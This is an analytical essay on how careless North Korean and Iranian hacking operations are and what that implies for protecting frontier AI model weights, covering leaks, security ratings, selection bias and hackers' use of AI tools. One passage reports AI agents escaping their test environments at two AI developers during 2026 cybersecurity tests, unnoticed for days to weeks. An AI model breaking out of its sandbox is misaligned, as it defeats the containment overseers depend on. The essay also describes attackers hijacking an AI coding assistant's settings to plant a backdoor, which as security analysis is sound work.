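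The other incident came to light in April 2026. Contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models they weren't supposed to have, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They could use the models but not copy them, and they never reached the company's core network, where monitoring is presumably better. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview reachable for about two of them, until an outsider tipped the company off. Anthropic then cut off the access within 90 minutes.

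On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had rated Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below security level 3 (SL3) on RAND's scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic replied that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems.

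That objection to the exact rating is fair, because an outside reviewer can't see how a company has configured its alarms and could guess too low or too high. But the rating agrees with what Anthropic says about sophisticated state hackers, and a review with full access would have to find much stronger defences to put the company at SL4. If the rating is right, both companies should be able to stop most of what Contagious Interview does. They would be less secure against a skilled insider, because anything below SL3 falls short of the level meant for insiders. Neither could count on stopping a determined OC4 operation.

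Reaching SL4 would be expensive. Rosen said the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more anyway.

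The companies have been adding protection against spies among their staff and visitors. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence agencies to watch for risks inside the company. These measures could help against a fake employee, particularly one who has to turn up in person, but they would do little against a hacker using a real employee's laptop from abroad.

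### Known thefts of weights

There seems to be no publicly known theft of a frontier model's weights by North Korea or Iran. Published accounts of the operations described so far mention cryptocurrency, email, passwords, databases and source code, but not frontier weights. The coverage of the Financial Times report warns that the companies are vulnerable but doesn't describe a theft. There could be a less publicised accusation, and developers might not announce every theft they discover.

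In 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which somebody posted online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with researchers. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, which a customer's employee leaked in January 2024. In both cases the weights got out through people the developer had given access, or through their organisations, rather than through a break-in by state hackers.

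In September 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Accusations that Chinese companies have copied American models usually concern distillation rather than theft of weights. Distillation means asking a model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. The copy is imperfect, and the weights never leave the developer's servers.

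Developers are making distillation harder and checking their customers more carefully. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects this to make stealing weights more attractive by comparison. For North Korea and Iran, the attraction also depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of those anyone can download. If a downloadable model is good enough for writing phishing emails or malware, they have little reason to risk an operation against a frontier developer.

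The LLaMA and Mistral leaks became public because somebody put the files online. A state that wanted a model for its own hackers would have good reason to keep its copy private.

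## What exposed operations reveal about hidden ones

The public record of North Korean and Iranian hacking leaves out thefts that nobody has found. Careless hackers are easier to find, so the record probably overrepresents them, a problem statisticians call selection bias.

### An invented example

Suppose hackers carry out 100 careless operations and 100 careful ones, and that 90% of the careless operations eventually come to light but only 20% of the careful ones do.

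| | Careless | Careful | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Known operations | 90 | 20 | 18% |
| Hidden operations | 10 | 80 | 89% |

Although 89% of the hidden operations were careful, 82% of the 110 known ones were careless, so someone who read only about the known operations might conclude that these hackers are generally careless.

The result depends on how common carelessness is. If a fraction *c* of all operations are careless, then 0.1*c* are careless and hidden, while 0.8(1 − *c*) are careful and hidden. With these rates, most hidden operations are careful whenever *c* is below 8/9, or about 89%. If 95% of operations were careless, only about 30% of the hidden ones would be careful.

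If careless and careful operations came to light equally often, a record that was 82% careless would mean that 82% of all operations were careless. But the same record could also arise if careless operations were a smaller share of the total and came to light more often. We can't tell from the record alone which is the case.

Nor does "known" mean "stopped". As at Onnara, the hackers could have finished all 110 known operations before anyone noticed them.

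### Data that could replace the invented rates

To replace the invented numbers, researchers would need to know how common careless operations are and how often careless and careful operations are each discovered. The attackers' own records are a good starting point, because they list victims whether or not the victims noticed the attack.

SentinelLABS found that several Contagious Interview servers ran a program that handed out the malware and logged people's names, email addresses, phone numbers and the date of each step they took. The logs covered more than 230 people between mid-January and the end of March 2025. Researchers could ask a random sample of these people whether they had noticed the attack, when, and whom they had told.

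The answers would need careful interpretation because some of the 230 had only started a fake job test and never downloaded anything, and a few entries were the operators' own trial runs, under names such as "test user" and "Lazaro". A bigger problem is that the logs came from servers the operators had left exposed, so any rate calculated from them would apply only to careless operations. The monthly reports in the Charming Kitten leak have a similar limitation, since they cover one unit whose files got out.

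Red-team exercises could fill part of the gap. A company pays outside testers to break in and doesn't warn its security staff, so it knows about every intrusion and can count how many the staff noticed. Some testers could reuse servers and malware already on public lists, while others use new ones. The difference in detection rates would show how much an attacker's carelessness helps a victim detect a break-in. For protecting model weights, that matters more than how often researchers write about an operation later. The exercises would not show how many real hackers behave like the careless testers.

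Ecologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have missed that could, in principle, also estimate the number of hidden hacking operations. Suppose two security companies search independently, each finds 80 operations, and 50 are on both lists. The second company found 50 of the first company's 80, or 62.5%. If it also found 62.5% of all operations, the total is 80 ÷ 0.625 = 128. Together the companies know of 110, so 18 would still be hidden.

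This estimate is much too low if the same operations are easy for everyone to find. Suppose each company finds 70% of the careless operations and 10% of the careful ones among the same 200. Each list then has 80 operations (70 careless and 10 careful), and we should expect 50 to be on both lists (49 careless and one careful). These are the same numbers that gave an estimate of 18 hidden operations, but here 90 are hidden, most of them careful.

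Intelligence agencies that read hackers' communications may have better figures. Nobody seems to have published any.

### The best case for inferring weakness

Selection bias is a weaker objection if the same people carry out both the known and the hidden operations, because people and teams tend to keep their habits. A team that used one VPN exit for six servers in an exposed operation probably did the same in others.

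Some exposures also give a less biased sample than a list of detected attacks. An infostealer log or a leaked work folder shows whatever the operator was doing, including work that no victim had noticed. The Funnull programmer used one browser for several jobs under false names, and neither of the two employers described earlier seems to have noticed. The programmer's hidden work was about as careless as the known work. We still see only operators whose computers someone got into, but within that group the bias is much smaller.

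The lapses also span too many years and teams to be the fault of one bad employee. They range from the Sony hackers' shared device in 2014 to the North Korean database that Expel found in 2026, and Iranian groups left servers unprotected in 2015 and again in 2020. Many teams in both countries apparently haven't learned from more than ten years of published reports.

North Korea's incentives help explain why. SentinelLABS writes that the government sets annual earnings quotas for its cyber teams, which must also fund themselves. A team that needs money by December has little reason to spend a week hiding its servers when it could be infecting more people. According to Clifford and colleagues, the leadership also keeps reorganising the units so that they compete for Kim Jong Un's favour. Nearly all six Lazarus groups in their study steal money, either as their main job or to pay for spying.

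I'd give these incentives more weight than any count of exposed servers, because teams that no one has found also face pressure to earn money.

Some operators also miss intruders in their own systems. The Contagious Interview teams failed to notice Stykas for 22 months. This is only modest evidence about how well they hide in other people's networks, because an operator can be good at avoiding detection and still be careless about securing their own systems.

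The case is fairly strong for the mass campaigns. Most of Contagious Interview's hidden operations are probably about as sloppy as the known ones.

### Better teams and rarer targets

The argument is much weaker for other units. Kudelski's two clusters differed in how well they hid their addresses, and the developers of the HAProxy backdoor worked hard to hide it. The security company ESET (2026) lists North Korean activity from April to September 2026 as separate operations with different aims. One targeted drone technology, another expanded its malware for phones, Windows and Linux, and a third moved up the software supply chain. We can infer little about the others from a carelessly run server in one of these operations.

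Teams can also pass victims to each other. ESET found that FilthyFeline, part of the Iranian group OilRig, appeared to have taken over access to a mobile data provider in Uzbekistan from BladedFeline, another part of OilRig. ESET does not suggest that either was more careful. But if a careless team breaks in and a different team does the stealing, evidence about the break-in may not apply to the theft. BitMEX suspected a similar division of work behind the North Korean attempt to trick its employee.

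A quiet period is weak evidence of stealth. ESET saw less Iranian activity in the previous six months, and thinks the most likely reason is that Iran's own internet restrictions hindered the hackers.

The weights of a frontier model would be an unusual target, so a government that wanted them would probably choose its team with some care. Suppose only one North Korean team in ten is careful, but the leadership gives this job to a careful team three times out of four. The general standard of North Korean hacking then hardly affects the chance of facing a careful team. I made up these numbers too, but the direction seems right.

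The best team might not always get the job. A fake recruiter might infect an AI company's engineer by luck, and a team that competes with its colleagues might try to steal the weights itself instead of handing over the access. The leadership may also keep its best thieves on their current work, because a stolen model might not be worth as much to it as another theft like Bybit. Still, attackers in general seem increasingly interested in such targets, since *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) says that Google has reported attacks on proprietary AI assets.

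Governments also sometimes send a careless team after an important target, as Russia did in 2018.

### Lapses by stronger states

In April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, travelled to The Hague to break into the wireless network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation was examining the nerve agent used on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. The officers came on diplomatic passports, two of which had consecutive numbers. They parked a hired car at the hotel next door, with an antenna and computers in the boot.

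Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped the GRU officers on 13 April before they got in. One officer had kept a taxi receipt for a trip from a street beside a GRU base to a Moscow airport. A laptop held traces of earlier trips, including one to Lausanne, where GRU hackers had broken into an anti-doping official's computer in 2016.

The GRU is one of the world's most capable hacking organisations, and these mistakes are as basic as any in the North Korean and Iranian cases. The Dutch found the receipt and the laptop only after stopping the officers, so the two lapses helped reveal who the men were and what else they had done, but did not protect the chemical weapons organisation. In Lausanne, a similar team using the same equipment had succeeded.

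China's best-known lapse came from i-Soon, a Shanghai contractor that hacks for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 someone published hundreds of its internal files. Employees complained about their pay in the leaked chats, so a disgruntled insider is a natural suspect, but nobody has publicly established who did it. The Washington Post reported that a spreadsheet in the files listed 3 terabytes of call records from the South Korean phone company LG Uplus. If the spreadsheet is accurate, i-Soon took three times as much data as a 1 TB AI model contains, even though it could not protect its own files.

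The United States has also lost control of hacking tools. Starting in August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools that researchers tied to the National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, helped North Korea's WannaCry ransomware spread in 2017. Reuters reported in 2016 that investigators were examining whether an agency operative had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier and Russian hackers had found them there. No one has publicly confirmed this explanation. If it is right, an operative with some of the most advanced tools anyone had seen made a mistake much like leaving an open directory on a rented server.

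The CIA took about a year to learn that an insider had stolen its hacking tools, and found out only because WikiLeaks published material about them in March 2017. The agency's own review concluded that it might still not have known about the theft if the thief had quietly given the tools to another state. Even strong attackers can therefore miss a breach of their own systems.

AI developers have also been slow to detect security incidents. In cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies took days to weeks to notice, according to *Being a North Korean Hacker Is About to Be Less Fun* (Uren, 2026). Uren contrasts them with Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff spotted unusual data transfers from their own research systems during a test on 28 July and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

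A lapse is evidence of weakness only if weak attackers make it more often than strong ones. Russia, China and the United States have all had serious lapses, so we can infer little about a group's skill from its having had one. We might learn more from how often a group has them. North Korean and Iranian operators probably make more mistakes per operation than the National Security Agency does, but nobody outside these organisations knows how many operations any of them carries out. Many of the companies that publish research on hacking groups are also American or have American customers, and they write far more about North Korea and Iran than about the United States.

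### How groups respond to exposure

If groups learned from exposure, they would become harder to find, and old cases would be a poor guide to what they do now. SentinelLABS observed the Contagious Interview operators between March and June 2025 and found that they mostly did not learn. Validin blocked their accounts on its scanning service within about 15 minutes, but when they came back with new addresses, it left one account open to see what they would do.

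The operators took the research seriously. They followed a public list of Lazarus servers on GitHub and sometimes searched Validin for a new entry within an hour after it appeared. On 12 March, one of them looked up the domain webcamfixer and apparently posted the link on Slack, and four colleagues opened it within two minutes. For most of the domains they searched, they read every outside report that Validin linked to.

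Yet the hackers changed very little. After finding that researchers could search for the page title "SkillMaster", they changed the title of one website to "SkillUp" but left "SkillMaster" on another. They removed one domain's address record a few hours after confirming that researchers had linked it to them. Mostly, they replaced whatever hosting companies and registrars shut down.

This may have been sensible, since a new domain costs a few dollars and people kept falling for the fake job tests. SentinelLABS also suggests that each operator managed only part of the infrastructure and competed with the others, so nobody had much reason to organise a general clean-up. An operator whose own servers survived might even benefit when a colleague lost some.

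The operators were more careful when buying domains than when setting up servers. They checked whether anyone had already reported a domain as malicious, in one case about eight minutes before registering it. This makes a defender's list of known malicious domains less useful, because the newest ones won't be on it. But the operators kept making mistakes on their servers, such as leaving folders and victim logs open to anyone.

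The exposed hackers knew how researchers were finding them and chose to keep working, so their behaviour is better evidence of their priorities than of their ability. Hackers inside an AI company's network would have much more reason to fix a mistake they knew about. They could replace a server in an afternoon, but if they lost access to the network, they might never regain it.

SentinelLABS expected the group to change its methods after the study came out in September 2025. The next year, Expel found the exposed panel database, which suggests that some North Korean hackers were still careless, though perhaps on another team.

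Uren thinks stronger pressure may now come from inside North Korea. In the summer of 2026, news emerged that former military intelligence operatives had hacked the country's own banks and kept the money. The news site Daily NK reported that officials in the Reconnaissance General Bureau feared they would be punished too. Some state hackers also work with criminal ransomware groups, which lets them earn money privately. Uren expects "substantial tightening of operational controls" on hacking teams, perhaps including less ransomware.

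This forecast is more about theft from the state than exposure by foreign researchers, and the two problems need different solutions. A manager who wants to catch embezzlers will record what operators do, but records of this kind are what leaked from Charming Kitten. Stricter rules against private work could improve operational security, since fewer personal accounts on work computers would mean fewer links to operators' real identities.

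North Korea has already tried tight control on its fake IT workers. According to Uren, defectors have described screen monitoring, isolation, limits on movement and strict quotas. Some of these workers still downloaded infostealers and kept default passwords. Uren's evidence that North Korea's hackers have more freedom than these workers includes a 2014 report, so the difference between the two groups may be smaller now. I expect tighter control would make operators more obedient, but I am less sure it would make them more careful.

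### How AI tools change the mistakes

AI tools can remove some of the errors that have helped defenders. A fake recruiter can now avoid awkward English without translating each message in a browser that keeps a record of it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes how UNC1069, the North Korean group behind the Axios attack, used Google's Gemini model to write messages, some in Spanish, to trick cryptocurrency workers. An operator who thought to ask could also have a model search a program for the programmer's nickname before release, or check that a server's folders are not public.

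Another use of AI models is to rewrite malware. Google found an experimental program, PROMPTFLUX, designed to send its own source code to Gemini every hour and get back a version that antivirus software would not recognise. Google has not linked the program to any group, and the version it examined could not yet break into anything. If this technique works, matching file hashes will become much less useful for detecting malware.

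In November 2026 Google described a suspected North Korean group, MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, that had broken into cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the group used AI to deceive people and abused its victims' AI tools. It used fake recruiters and imitation video-call services, then told people to run a script to fix a technical fault. Google thinks a language model probably wrote the code that this script launched, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026).

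The hackers also changed a settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so that it would download a backdoor the next time the victim used it. They labelled their GitHub access tokens as Microsoft Copilot, another AI assistant. An AI assistant fetching files looks like normal work at a company full of programmers, so the same trick might go unnoticed for some time at an AI developer.

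AI tools give hackers new ways to expose themselves. The Iranian group MuddyWater asked Gemini for help with malware, sometimes posing as a student with a final project. It pasted in a script containing the address of its command-and-control server and the encryption key for its messages. Google used this information to disrupt the campaign.

Unlike most of the earlier lapses, this one may let the AI company see a tool before the operators use it on a victim, because they ask for help with code while they are still building or repairing it. Google does not say whether it prevented a theft. The lapse still shows that an AI company can hold evidence against hackers, as email providers did in the Park case. PROMPTFLUX carried a similar risk because its author had written a Gemini access key into the program, which can be traced to an account.

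Hackers can avoid this by running a downloaded model on their own computers, where no company sees what they type. They would still have to keep those computers secure.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes a sophisticated tool on a badly protected machine. Google found a server, open to outsiders, that held exploit_agent, a system combining several AI models, some run locally and some commercial. When a software maker released a security patch, the system would compare the old code with the new, identify the flaw the patch had fixed, write an attack and launch it. The server also held data stolen from victims.

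North Korea and Iran do not appear to have been involved with this server. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google attributed it to Russian speakers because the code contained comments in Russian, and named no group or state. The comments are fairly weak evidence, because an AI model will write comments in any language its user wants. One comment was an instruction to put access keys in the settings file and not in a chat, so somebody had thought about protecting the keys even though the server was left open.

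News reports differ on what exploit_agent did. Otto writes that it carried out an attack from start to finish without a human. EconoTimes reports Google's caveat that this describes what the system was set up to do, not what this copy verifiably did. I find the narrower version safer. The stolen data shows that someone using the server had attacked real victims, apparently French media, entertainment and education websites, but they could have used the ordinary scripts for guessing passwords and planting web shells that were also on the server.

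For now, these AI systems tend to make attackers faster but easier to detect. Google says they "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that defenders can look for (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). These traces help only if defenders respond before the attack is over, and a faster attack gives them less time. Large files still take time to copy, so speed would help a thief of model weights more in finding the file than in copying it.

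Google expects the tools to become stealthier as the models improve. If so, an average team could soon make fewer of the mistakes seen in public cases, and anyone judging by those cases would overestimate how easy such teams are to find. Teams will probably not all improve at once. Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups were using AI more, but that some had adopted it much further than others.
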